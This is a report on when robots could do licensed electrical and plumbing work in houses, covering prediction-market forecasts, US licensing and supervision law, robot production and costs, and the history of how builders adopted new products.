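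The gain depends on how much of robotics research has to happen in the physical world. Suppose half of a project's time goes on design, programming and analysis, and the other half on making parts and testing real robots. If AI does the first half ten times faster, the project takes 55 per cent of the original time, so progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, progress would only be twice as fast. To go faster, researchers would need more robots to run tests side by side, or simulators good enough to replace many of the tests.

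If research at its present pace would produce a robot that can wire a new house in 2040, research 1.8 times as fast from now on would produce one in about 2034. The half-and-half split is only an illustration. Some respondents in 2023 may already have allowed for AI's help, in which case this estimate counts part of the effect twice.

Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if each of several inputs had been halved. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress most, and that less effort by researchers or slower progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. If robotics is similar, millions of AI researchers would help less than many more robots. But the answers are guesses, and so many were extreme that Grace and colleagues suspected some people had misunderstood the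 question.

Experts disagree about when AI will be good enough to do most of this research. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that some experts expect AI's abilities to explode as it contributes to its own development. The median respondent to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey thought there was about an even chance that this argument was broadly correct, but the question assumed that machines could already do every task, including wiring. For house wiring, it matters more how much AI helps robotics before machines reach that point. The record on mathematics makes an early speed-up more plausible than it seemed in 2023.

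### Current forecasts and their wording

The most direct current forecast about a licensed trade comes from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In February 2026, Manifold's *Will a robot be created that can fully substitute for a plumber* gave a 65 per cent chance of this happening before 2040, down from 69 per cent in September 2025.

Under the question's strict conditions, the robot must "fully substitute for and replace a plumber, including all of their job duties". It has to climb ladders, work in confined spaces, solder copper, clear drains, repair gas lines, install boilers, and give customers accurate estimates. Two independent organisations have to confirm its abilities, and there must be evidence that it matches human plumbers on real jobs. Traders still asked whether a team of robots would count, and whether the question covered repairs or only new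 buildings. The conditions include repairs, but the person who wrote the question decides the outcome.

In Manifold's prediction market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, the chance of a robot like this before 2030 fell from 67 per cent in January 2025 to 49 per cent in December. The robot must do at least five kinds of chore in ordinary homes and fail no more than 5 per cent of the time, but it may take up to five times as long as a person. Traders argued about whether polished company videos were evidence of reliability. These prices predate the 2026 results in unfamiliar homes, so they may now be too low.

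Forecasters give higher odds to easier tests. In May 2026, Manifold traders put the chance of a robot capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "Coffee Test" before 2029 at 73 per cent. The test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 74 per cent chance that a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000 would be commercially available before 2030. The question's title sets no standard for how well the robot must do those tasks.

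Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, expect faster progress than most, giving a 75 per cent chance that a team of robots would build a house, including its utilities, by the end of 2033. Their forecasts for mathematics have held up better than the surveys', since they gave an 85 per cent chance of AI writing a number theory paper worthy of a leading journal by the end of 2029. That is some reason to take their house forecast seriously, but they could still be wrong about plumbing.

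| What the robot has to do | Forecast | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | 73% before 2029 | May 2026 | Manifold |
| Learn new tasks from video and cost under $20,000 | 74% before 2030 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
| Do five kinds of chore in ordinary homes | 49% before 2030 | December 2025 | Manifold |
| Build a whole house | 75% by the end of 2033 | December 2025 | Ren and Khoja |
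| Wire a new house | 50% by about 2040 | October 2023 | Grace and colleagues |
| Do everything a plumber does | 65% before 2040 | February 2026 | Manifold |
| Change a baby's nappy safely and be on sale to the public | Median of July 2041 | October 2025 | Metaculus |

These forecasts are inconsistent. A robot crew that can build a whole house can also wire it, yet forecasters give a higher chance to robots building a house by 2033 than to robots wiring one by 2040. Changing a nappy sounds easier than replacing a plumber, but forecasters expect it later. Different people made the forecasts at different times, and only 18 had answered the nappy question. That question also requires a product on sale to the public, so forecasters have to consider caution about letting robots handle babies as well as the robot's skill.

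Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary even more, and some exclude manual work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work, at no more than five times their cost, so its forecast does not cover plumbing or electrical work. If most of the panel ever agrees this century that such a system exists, the median expert expects that to happen by 2050.

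A Metaculus question about the first general AI system does include a robot, but its median date in October 2026 was twenty years earlier, in November 2030. The AI must pass tests of conversation, knowledge and programming, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from instructions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies these conditions. One successful assembly is enough. This takes impressive dexterity, but the parts are all new and come in a box, and none of them are electrically live.

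Traders on the Manifold copy gave an expected year of 2036 in April 2026. Part of the gap with Metaculus arises because Manifold's figure is an average over dates as late as 2100. A small chance of a very late date makes an average later but barely affects a median.

Of these questions, Ren and Khoja's comes closest to asking when robots could do the electrical and plumbing work in a new house. The house must have at least 1,200 square feet, and the robots must do everything on site without human intervention, from reading the plans to installing the utilities. The house must also meet technical standards like California's 2025 health and safety requirements for homes. It would still count if a city refused to certify it because no person had been involved.

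## Could a robot legally do licensed work?

A robot can probably do licensed work legally if a licensed electrician operates it as a tool. It is less clear whether a robot may wire part of a house by itself while an electrician supervises on site, because lawmakers wrote American licensing rules for people. Remote supervision would be the hardest to do legally, since several states require supervisors of unlicensed workers to be on site.

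### Who may do electrical work

The Texas Occupations Code's *Texas Electrical Safety and Licensing Act* (2003) bars any person or business from doing electrical work without a licence. The term covers "any labor or material" used to install, maintain or extend a wiring system, so it seems to include drilling a stud for a cable as well as connecting the cable. Even new apprentices need a licence before their first job, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Electrical Safety and Licensing Frequently Asked Questions*.

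California certifies the electricians who work for licensed electrical contractors. California Labor Code section 108 defines them as people who "engage in the connection of electrical devices", apart from very low-power connections. Someone who only drills holes and pulls cable may therefore not need certification, though officials could read the definition more broadly.

New York City allows a person to do electrical work only as a licensed master electrician or under a master's "direct and continuing supervision". Its plumbing rule is almost identical. Both appear in the city's *Licensing and Registration of Businesses, Trades and Occupations Engaged in Building Work*. The current electrical rule took effect in December 2025.

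England has no general licence for electricians. Anyone may wire a house, but for larger jobs, such as adding a circuit, either a building control body must check the work or an installer registered with an approved scheme must certify it. But firms that work on gas pipes and appliances must be on the Gas Safe Register.

### A robot as a tool

The American rules restrict who may "perform" the work, but their definitions do not settle whether a person who starts a machine performs the work it then does. Ordinary practice suggests they do. No one expects a power drill to have a licence, and the same reasoning extends to the ceiling-drilling robots and remote-controlled cable cutters that contractors already use, because a worker decides what to drill or cut, sets up the machine and checks the result.

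This reasoning weakens as the robot makes more of the decisions. Suppose a robot plans the cable's route, chooses where to drill and moves an outlet because a pipe is in the way, while the electrician only switches the robot on. The robot would be doing much of what the state tests electricians on, and the definitions set no point at which a tool becomes a worker.

In New York City, a person needs a welder's licence to do "manual welding work" on a building's structural parts. Read literally, this rule does not cover a machine that welds by itself. The city's electrical and plumbing rules have no word like "manual", so robots would not be exempt from them on the same grounds.

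A robot company probably couldn't avoid licensing by arguing that its robot isn't a person, because the company still sends the robot to the house and charges for the job. In Texas, it would be a business offering to do electrical work, so it would need a contractor's licence and a master electrician, either as its owner or on its staff.

### A robot working by itself on site

Suppose an electrician works downstairs while a robot wires the bedrooms. If officials treat the robot as a tool, the electrician is legally doing both jobs, but if they treat it as an unlicensed worker, the rules for trainees apply.

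Texas's supervision rules would suit a robot fairly well in practice. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Texas Administrative Code* (current to March 2024) does not require a licensed person to watch an apprentice continuously, only to be on site and to review and inspect the apprentice's work. But an apprentice must be "an individual" with an apprentice's licence, and applicants must be at least 16 years old.

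A robot fits California's rules for trainees even less well. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Definition of a trainee*, an uncertified person must register with the state and take classes. In New York City, the people a master electrician supervises must be direct employees of the firm, and the firm must prove this with records such as payroll and social security payments.

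So a robot could not qualify as a trainee in any of the three places. Wherever the licensing rules apply, it either counts as a tool or may not do the work. The first officials who have to decide whether it counts as a tool will therefore have a lot of power.

Officials' decisions can be hard to overturn in court. The Appellate Division, First Department deferred to New York City over the factory-made plumbing in the Brooklyn tower, and a New York court might well defer again if the city decided that an electrician legally performs the work that a robot does in the next room. Courts in some other states give officials less leeway.

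The Brooklyn ruling depended on where workers joined the pipes, not on who or what joined them. A company could therefore rely on it to use a robot in a New York module factory, but not to have the robot join the same pipes in the finished building.

### Remote supervision

A contractor would save more if one electrician in an office could watch robots in a dozen houses. Most of the rules above would forbid this if officials treated the robots as trainees. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Employment of Electrician Trainees* (2006) requires "direct, on-site supervision", and Texas also requires a licensed person on site. Colorado's *Senate Bill 25-165* (2025) defines direct supervision as physical presence at the same address.

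New York City is more flexible. A master electrician can supervise through up to three levels of competent supervisors, and the definition doesn't expressly require the master to be there constantly. The city reserves the term "direct supervision" for work where a licensed or specially qualified person must be present throughout. But the looser kind of supervision still includes inspecting the work in the field and supervising job sites, so a master who only watched a screen probably wouldn't meet the definition.

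These rules apply to supervising someone else's work, so an electrician who steered a robot's arms from another city could argue that they were doing the work themselves and the rules didn't apply. They would still need a licence valid where the house was. Steering a robot remotely may therefore be easier to fit within the law than letting it work alone, but it saves much less labour because each robot needs an electrician's full attention.

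Some places already relax supervision for trainees who have shown they can do the work. Oregon offers advanced apprentices "indirect supervision licenses" under *OAR 839-011-0280* of the Oregon Administrative Rules. Washington State lets some trainees work without on-site supervision during their last six months, according to Shields's (2021) memo for the National Conference of State Legislatures, *Electrician Supervising Requirements*. In Victoria, Australia, the safety regulator sets different levels of supervision for different kinds of electrical work, according to OHS Reps' *Updated Supervision Requirements for Apprentice Electricians*.

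A state could do the same for robots. It might let a well-tested robot staple cable in an empty house unsupervised, but require an electrician in the room when it works on a panel. The Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry already offers remote virtual electrical inspections, so it accepts that a person can judge some wiring from a distance. But an inspector looks at work that has stopped, while a supervisor may have to stop a robot before it drills into a water pipe.

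### Work that needs no electrician's licence

Some of the Texas act's many exemptions would let a robot work without anyone having to settle whether it is a tool. The act does not apply to electrical work on buildings in agricultural use, whoever does it, so it would not stop a robot from wiring a barn today. It also exempts wiring that licensed manufacturers do while building manufactured or modular homes, except for the cables that bring power in from the utility. A robot's legal position is therefore much clearer in a Texas housing factory than in a house being built on site.

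Homeowners are a harder case. Texas lets people work without a license on the wiring of a home they own and live in, unless the city regulates that work. An owner who bought a robot and ran it would probably qualify for this exemption if the robot counts as a tool, but a company that brought its own robot and charged for the job would not. It is less clear whether an owner who rented a robot for a weekend would qualify, particularly if the rental company's software made all the decisions.

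California's certification rule covers people who work for electrical contractors, so it does not apply to owners who wire their own homes. New York City's master electrician rule lists exceptions, including one for low-voltage work, but none for homeowners. A homeowner there who cannot legally add a circuit by hand could not legally use a robot to do it either.

England's law on wiring avoids most of the American problem because it puts more weight on whether the finished work is safe than on who did it. A homeowner or an unregistered firm could have a robot add the circuit, as long as building control was told about it and checked the result. But a firm would still need to be registered to have the robot connect a gas boiler.

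### How many robots could one electrician oversee?

Suppose a licensed electrician does nothing but oversee *k* robots, and each works at a fraction *r* of a person's speed. Their output per hour of the electrician's time, compared with an electrician working alone, is

k × r.

Three robots, each working at a third of a person's speed, only match what the electrician would have produced, while ten produce about 3.3 times as much.

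Many states limit how many apprentices one licensed electrician may supervise. Shields quoted the limits in 12 states and Puerto Rico as of February 2021, and the table shows how they would work if officials applied them to robots. Robots in early 2026 were typically three to ten times slower than people, so the table gives results for both ends of that range.

| Limit per licensed electrician | Where it applied to apprentices | Output with robots at 1/3 speed | Output with robots at 1/10 speed |
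|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Massachusetts | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Wyoming | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Arkansas, Colorado, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska, Oklahoma | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | Puerto Rico | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | Invented example | 3.3 | 1.0 |

Connecticut's rule would be stricter still for large firms, because a firm with ten apprentices needed 24 journeymen or contractors.

The table is too gloomy in one respect, because an electrician rarely has to watch every robot all the time. If each robot needs a share *s* of the electrician's hour and the electrician spends the rest of it working, total output is

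kr + (1 − ks).

Each extra robot adds *r* − *s* to output, so it helps only if its speed as a fraction of a person's (*r*) is greater than the share of an electrician's time it takes up (*s*). With robots that work at a third of a person's speed and each need six minutes an hour (*s* = 0.1), one robot raises output to 1.23, three to 1.7 and ten to 3.3. Robots at a tenth of a person's speed would add nothing. A limit of three robots would therefore roughly halve the contractor's possible output.

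On-site rules would also take away one of a slow robot's main advantages, its long working hours. If a robot that works at a fifth of a person's speed may run only during an electrician's eight-hour shift, it does about an hour and a half's worth of the electrician's work a day instead of four hours' worth.

Under current law, however, these limits count apprentices and other unlicensed people. If a robot is a tool, the limits don't apply, and the only limit is how many robots an electrician can responsibly oversee. If a state counted robots as apprentices, contractors would have to choose between robots and apprentices. In Massachusetts, a contractor could pair a journeyman with one or the other, and the apprentice would often be faster. A contractor who chose the robot would also train fewer future electricians.

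### Inspection, safety rules and liability

Passing an inspection doesn't excuse unlicensed work. New York City can cite somebody for unlicensed wiring even when the wiring meets the code, although a master electrician can then apply for a permit to correct the paperwork. A city could use a similar procedure to be lenient towards robots, but no contractor would want to depend on it.

Robots would also change what an inspection needs to catch. Testing almost any sample of outlets would reveal a mistake the robot made in every box, but most samples would miss a fault that occurred in one connection in a thousand, and that fault could be in every house the robot had wired. An inspector might therefore reasonably ask for the robot's own test record of each connection.

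Workplace safety law applies to the people near the robot. In the United States, employers have a general duty to protect their workers from recognised hazards that could kill or seriously injure them. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces this duty, has long relied on general rules like this instead of a standard written for robots. Specific rules on falls, moving machinery and live wires also protect anyone who shares the site.

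The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was developed largely for factories, where engineers can fence off a robot or plan the area around it. In a half-built house, the layout changes daily, and plumbers and drywall crews walk through. Humanoids pose an extra difficulty because the usual emergency response is to cut the power, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody. A contractor could keep other people out while the robot worked, but this would bring back the delays that Japan's early building robots caused.

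The licence holder would be responsible for much of what went wrong. In Colorado, an electrician who employs or directly supervises an apprentice is responsible for the apprentice's work and can face discipline for it under *C.R.S. Section 12-115-115*. In New York City, one master electrician is fully responsible for all of a business's electrical work. If the city revokes that person's licence, the firm automatically loses its approval to operate until the city approves a replacement.

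These rules give electricians a strong reason to be cautious. A master who signs for the work of fifty robots risks a licence that took years to earn on software they cannot inspect. Some would refuse to sign, and others would charge for the risk. A contractor that had to pay for a house fire could try to recover the money from the robot's maker, but it might be hard to show whether the software, the cable or the robot's setup was at fault.

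New York City generally requires licence applicants to have $1 million of general liability insurance, and Texas requires electrical contractors to show that they can meet their financial obligations. An insurer could therefore keep robots off a site without any change in the law, by excluding them from the policy or charging too much to cover them. Insurers have little data on robots wiring houses to help them set a price. If a maker agreed to pay for its robots' mistakes, insurers could more easily decide to cover them and electricians to use them.

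### Regulators and unions

No bill, regulator's ruling or union contract clause from 2025 or 2026 appears to deal specifically with robots doing electrical or plumbing work. Some may still exist, because local rulings and contract clauses often get little publicity.

A regulator could act before a legislature does. The Texas Legislature meets in regular session only every two years, but the state's licensing department can make rules about what each class of licence holder may do. It could state that a journeyman may use robots and must inspect their work. But the department could not let a robot company operate without any licensed people, because the act requires them.

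The department would probably hear mostly from electricians. By law, seven of the nine members of its advisory board on electrical licensing are master electricians, journeymen or sign electricians, and three of the nine must belong to or be affiliated with a labour organisation. The board only gives advice. Its members have expert knowledge of what can go wrong with electrical work, but they would also be advising on machines that could take work from their own trade.

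Rules for robots might resemble New York City's rules for cranes. The city licenses crane operators and, for the largest cranes, requires them to show competence with the particular make and model. A city could similarly let a journeyman oversee a particular model of robot after a short course and a test. A named person would remain responsible, and the robot would not have to be classed as an apprentice.

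Unions have had little reason to fight construction robots this year. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that the building trades unions are already benefiting from the data centre boom, while some other unions are seeking more protection from AI. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes the same division, with unions welcoming the construction work but disliking the threat to other jobs.

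This is weak evidence about how the building trades would respond if a robot could wire a house. They would probably resist it less if it arrived while contractors were turning away jobs than if it arrived in a slump.

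## Once robots can do the work, how quickly would they spread?

If demand surged, factories could probably make enough robots within a few years to cover half the hours American electricians work. Contractors would probably be slower to adopt them, because successful new products in house building have often taken 15 to 40 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market. In some forecasts that assume advanced AI, robots spread much faster. Most economists in a 2026 survey expected only a moderate rise in economic growth, even if robots became very capable.

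All of this assumes that a robot can already wire a house to code and that the law lets one electrician oversee several robots.

### How many robots could factories make?

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI. The market research firm IDC counted about 18,000 shipments that year (CGTN, 2026).

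Humanoid robot shipments have continued to grow this year. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives more than 22,000. Full-year projections range from 50,000 to 60,000, about three times the 2025 total.

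These are large increases from a tiny base, and few of the robots do productive work yet. Denain and Rivière attribute most purchases to research and marketing. By Counterpoint Research's count, 13 per cent of shipments go to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehousing.

If robots suddenly became useful for most manual work, manufacturers would first have to build or convert factories. Building one takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant could take six to ten months. Chinese companies made more than 97 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, so American contractors would depend on imports at first. Tariffs or security rules could delay those imports further.

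The next limit is the supply of reducers, precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, one of the main types, and a typical humanoid needs six. Current output would therefore support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no reducers went to other buyers. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, because the parts need fine machining but not the clean rooms that computer chips do.

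Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. They checked these figures against past emergencies such as the Second World War, when annual growth in American fighter plane output rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold.

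Without a surge, output would be much lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, about a third of the low end of Denain and Rivière's range.

The reducer limit could be tighter for electrical work than for warehouse work, because a robot that folds stiff wires into a crowded box may need fingers, while a warehouse robot can manage with a simple gripper. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 actuators (motorised joints) in each hand, and if most makers copied that design, each robot could need three times as many reducers. A wiring robot doesn't need legs on a flat floor, though. Two arms on a wheeled base would use fewer parts, and factories already make about 570,000 robotic arms a year.

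### How many robots would electricians' work need?

If each of the 821,000 electricians' jobs takes 2,000 hours a year, half of the hours is 821 million. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year at a third of a person's speed does about 1,670 hours of an electrician's work, so supplying half of the hours would take about 490,000 robots. That is close to IDC's forecast of world output in 2030.

The result depends heavily on speed and working hours.

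| Case | Robots needed for half the hours |
|---|---|
| 5,000 hours a year at a third of a person's speed | 490,000 |
| 5,000 hours a year at a person's full speed | 160,000 |
| 5,000 hours a year at a tenth of a person's speed | 1.6 million |
| 2,000 hours a year at a third of a person's speed | 1.2 million |
| As in the first row, for all three licensed groups | 1.0 million |

The last row adds plumbers and heating and cooling workers, for a total of about 1.7 million jobs. The 5,000 hours in the first row equal nearly 14 hours a day, every day of the year. That is optimistic for a machine that has to travel between houses and wait for inspectors, especially where supervision rules limit it to an electrician's shift.

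Electrical contractors would also have to compete with other buyers for robots. Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* quotes the professional forecaster Yann Riviere, who points out that eliminating 7 million jobs would take "a lot of robots". By the same arithmetic, doing half the hours in those jobs would take 4.2 million robots, more than eight times as many as the electricians' hours would take. Moving boxes in a warehouse is also easier to automate than wiring, so warehouses would probably buy first. Contractors could outbid some of them, since an hour of an electrician's work costs more than an hour of a warehouse worker's.

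Suppose American electrical contractors got 5 per cent of the world's humanoids, a generous share for one occupation in one country. If the world made 3 million robots a year, contractors would have 490,000 in a little over three years. At IDC's figure of 510,000 a year, they would get only 25,500 annually. If each robot lasted five years, their fleet would never grow beyond about 128,000, enough for 13 per cent of electricians' hours. But if output kept growing at nearly 95 per cent a year, the rate IDC expects until 2030, contractors would reach 490,000 in the fifth year.

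So a shortage of robots could delay adoption for several years. The shortage could last for decades only if output stopped growing, which is unlikely if robots are useful enough for contractors to want half a million of them.

### What would an hour of robot work cost?

Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost vary widely. The investment bank William Blair estimates in *The Sub-$10 Hourly Wage* that a humanoid now costs about $100,000 and will cost $20,000 to $30,000 at large scale, with operating costs below $10 an hour by the early 2030s. IDC's 2025 figures already imply an average of about $24,000 per robot, but many of those were small models that could not carry a ladder. The consultancy Roland Berger projects $2 an hour in *Humanoid robots* but acknowledges that humanoids have very few productive uses today. In *How much will robots cost in the future?*, RethinkX, a think tank known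 for bold technology forecasts, predicts less than $1 an hour before 2035.

None of these figures is the cost of an hour's worth of an electrician's work. A slow robot takes several hours to do that much, and somebody has to oversee it. If a robot costs *P*, works *H* hours a year, runs at a fraction *v* of a person's speed and takes up a share *s* of an electrician's time, and the electrician costs *w* an hour, then

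cost per hour of work done = (0.3P/H + sw) / v.

The 0.3 is based on a robot that lasts five years and needs repairs costing a tenth of its price each year. For illustration, suppose an electrician costs the contractor $45 an hour, including taxes, benefits and insurance, and each robot needs six minutes of oversight an hour (*s* = 0.1).

| Price of robot | Hours a year | Speed relative to a person | Cost per hour of electrician's work |
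|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5,000 | one third | $31.50 |
| $100,000 | 2,000 | one third | $58.50 |
| $25,000 | 5,000 | one third | $18.00 |
| $25,000 | 2,000 | one third | $24.75 |
| $25,000 | 5,000 | one tenth | $60.00 |

At today's price, a robot would cost less than an electrician at $45 an hour only if it worked long hours. A cheap robot would do the same work for much less than the electrician if it worked at a third of a person's speed, but it would cost more at a tenth.

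Once the robot is cheap, most of the remaining cost is oversight. If the robot in the third row cost nothing, an hour's worth of work would still cost $13.50, because an electrician would spend six minutes overseeing each of the three hours the robot took. Robots at less than $1 an hour, as RethinkX forecasts, would therefore make little difference to a contractor unless they also became faster or needed less oversight.

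Few small contractors could keep a robot busy. One that used a $100,000 robot for 800 hours a year would pay about $126 for each hour's worth of work. Renting avoids this problem, and RethinkX reports that companies already offer robots for roughly $10 to $30 an hour. A contractor should pay at most *w*(*v* − *s*) an hour in rent, which is the value of the robot's work minus the cost of overseeing it. With the figures above, that is $10.50, near the bottom of today's range. A robot working at half a person's speed would be worth renting for up to $18 an hour.

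### Who would buy first?

Data centres look like the best early market. A large one keeps hundreds of electricians on a single site for months. It has long rows of nearly identical equipment, and there is a detailed digital model of the building. Robots could work there for long hours without being moved, and one electrician could oversee several in the same room. The owner loses money for every day the building opens late, and contractors are already short of people for this work. Big housing developments have some of the same advantages, but a single house built on its own has almost none of them.

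Surveys of earlier innovations partly support this order. *The Diffusion of Innovation in the Residential Building Industry* (Koebel, Papadakis and colleagues, 2004), a study for HUD, found that national and regional firms, apartment builders and makers of modular homes adopted new products earlier than local firms that built ordinary houses. Number of employees and output made no clear difference, though the sample had few very large firms. Builders who used union labour at least sometimes also adopted earlier, possibly because they worked on bigger projects or had better-trained crews.

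Koebel and colleagues also found that the more innovative builders insisted on established manufacturers who would stand behind their products. That would give robots from well-known tool companies an advantage over those from start-ups, even if the start-ups' robots were better.

Repairs would come last, for economic as well as technical reasons. Suppose an electrician drives 30 minutes to a house, spends 90 minutes finding and fixing a dead outlet, and drives back. If the electrician has to come anyway to supervise, bringing a robot saves little labor. A robot would save much more if it could travel by itself and work without anyone on site, which current law mostly rules out.

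Electricians mostly look after existing buildings. Suppose new construction accounts for 40 per cent of their hours (an invented figure). Robots that did four fifths of that work would do only 32 per cent of the total, so they could wire nearly every new house and still not do most of the trade's work.

Robots bought for housework might also do repairs in old houses. If millions of families already owned a robot for cleaning and laundry, those robots could replace faulty outlets with no travel time and no extra purchase, wherever the law lets owners work on their own wiring. Contractors would then lose small repairs even if they bought no robots.

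### How long earlier methods took

Flexible plastic water pipe, known as PEX, costs less than copper, takes less time to install and needs fewer joints. Europeans have used it since the 1970s. According to HUD's *Water Piping in the Home*, 10 per cent of new American single-family houses had it in 1997, 16 per cent in 2002 and 63 per cent in 2016.

The estimates below give a rough idea of how long each product would take to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the market. They come from fitting the S-shaped curve that Oster and Quigley used for building codes to data from only two dates per product. The data for PEX come from HUD, those for wall panels from Hudson's *Offsite Construction Adoption in the U.S.* (2026), and the rest from Koebel and colleagues.

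| Product in new single-family houses | Earlier share | Later share | Years from 10% to 90% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre-cement siding | 2% (1995) | 11% (2001) | 15 |
| Vinyl windows | 21% (1995) | 44% (2001) | 24 |
| Fibreglass entry doors | 6% (1995) | 16% (2001) | 24 |
| PEX water pipe | 10% (1997) | 63% (2016) | 31 |
| Pressed-strand floor sheets | 43% (1995) | 59% (2001) | 41 |
| Factory-made wall panels | 20% (1974) | 6% (2024) | shrinking |

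All but the last example in the table were successes, so the table makes adoption look faster than it usually is. Koebel and colleagues also tracked insulated wall panels and light steel framing, each of which still had less than 1 per cent of the market in 2001. Factory-made wall panels lost ground after a promising start. When Home Innovation Research Labs asked 300 builders in June 2025 why they didn't use more factory methods, the most common answer was that their houses were too complex or customised. Nearly half said building on site worked well for them.

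A robot is a tool rather than a part of the house, so nail guns may be a better guide. According to JLC's *A Brief History of Portable Nail Guns*, the first commercially successful model for building sites appeared in 1951–52, but manufacturers struggled to drive longer fasteners without recoil until about 1958. Carlson's undated article *Power Nailers and Staplers* cites estimates that more than 40 per cent of building and remodelling projects used the tools. Only a few years earlier, they had been largely confined to factories and huge housing developments, and most site builders preferred a hammer. Manufacturers claimed that the tools halved the time spent on jobs such as framing and roofing, so even a large claimed saving didn't lead small builders to adopt them quickly.

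Nearly all the power nailer's users could buy one without asking anyone else to change how they worked. Taylor and Levitt (2004), in *A New Model for Systemic Innovation Diffusion in Project-based Industries*, think this greatly affects how fast an innovation spreads. They cite government data on two products between the mid-1970s and early 1980s. A factory-made timber wall frame, which affected only carpenters, spread quickly over seven years. A wall that arrived with its pipes, wires and ducts already installed spread at about a quarter of that rate. This difference may explain why researchers disagree about whether builders are slow to innovate. Studies of changes within one trade tend to find that construction keeps up with manufacturing, while studies of changes that cross trades tend to find that it lags.

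Taylor and Levitt also followed two companies that tried to change several trades at once. One delivered each day's supplies for plumbers, electricians and duct installers in a single kit. The other made complete wall sections in a warehouse. Both had to keep teaching new subcontractors how to work together, because the crews changed from project to project, and both succeeded only after they brought the trades in-house. A national builder then bought the wall company but didn't want to employ the trades itself, and the method didn't spread through the rest of the builder's business.

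The licensed trades have sometimes refused to accept factory-made work. In 1945 the inventor Buckminster Fuller's factory-made Dymaxion house attracted 36,000 orders, but builders never put up another after the prototype. By Fuller's account, one reason was that electricians and plumbers demanded payment for taking apart and reassembling the factory-installed wiring and pipes.

A robot that ran ordinary cable through ordinary studs would change only one trade's work, so it could spread as fast as wall frames did. A robot that needed carpenters to place studs exactly, or that worked only with pre-wired panels, would probably spread much more slowly. Its maker might do better as an electrical contractor, hiring licensed electricians and selling finished wiring instead of robots.

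Almost no house builders use robots yet. A survey by the home builders' association found that 0 per cent of builders and remodelers used them in 2019, Pro Builder reported. Roof trusses, the technology they used most, covered about 64 per cent of the roof area of new homes in 2018, according to Home Innovation. Builders framed another third with rafters, even though trusses had been on sale for decades.

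### Forecasts of an industrial explosion

Some forecasters think these records are a poor guide to a world with advanced AI. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that physical industry could drive its own growth, because robots can build the factories that make more robots. At first, AI would direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories could copy themselves about once a year. If 500,000 robots doubled every year, there would be 16 million after five years.

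In the early stage, AI would affect the licensed trades before robots did. An AI watching through a headset could tell an untrained person where to drill and which wire goes to which terminal, though in most places that person would still need a licensed supervisor.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is more specific about timing. In it, superhuman AI systems design robots, companies convert car factories to make them, and output is on track for a million robots a month by mid-2028, about 200 times this year's rate. Denain and Rivière, whose figures are lower, assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that build robots.

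Both forecasts depend on very fast construction, since a robot industry can't double every year if each new factory takes two years to build. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the American and Chinese governments deal with permits by creating special economic zones without the usual red tape. This is plausible for factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and a factory owner can choose a place where officials are helpful.

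Houses, however, can't be moved to a special zone. Replacing eighty-year-old wiring means following the local town's code and working on someone's property. A robot boom in special zones would make robots cheap and plentiful everywhere, but thousands of local authorities would still decide what the robots could do in people's homes. The forecasts are therefore more useful as estimates of how quickly robots could become available than of how quickly they would take over electrical work.

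### The bottleneck argument

Economists who doubt that growth will explode often argue that the tasks machines can't speed up will hold back the rest. Suppose robots take over a share *a* of the work in a trade and become *M* times as productive as people at it, while the rest stays the same. A standard formula for total output, compared with today, is

Y = (aM^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily extra robot work can make up for the tasks that people still do. If robots take over 70 per cent of the work and ρ is −1, meaning the tasks are poor substitutes, making robots 10 times as productive raises output 2.7-fold. Making them 100 times as productive raises it only 3.3-fold, which is about the limit. With ρ at 0.5, meaning the tasks are good substitutes, the same improvements raise output 6-fold and 53-fold.

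The argument therefore depends on how far cheap robot labour can replace what is left. In old houses it could replace more than one might expect. Finding a bad joint takes skill because opening walls is expensive. If robots could strip a wall, replace the whole circuit and put up new drywall overnight for $200, nobody would need to find the joint. Plentiful robots could also make it cheaper to replace some old buildings than to keep repairing them.

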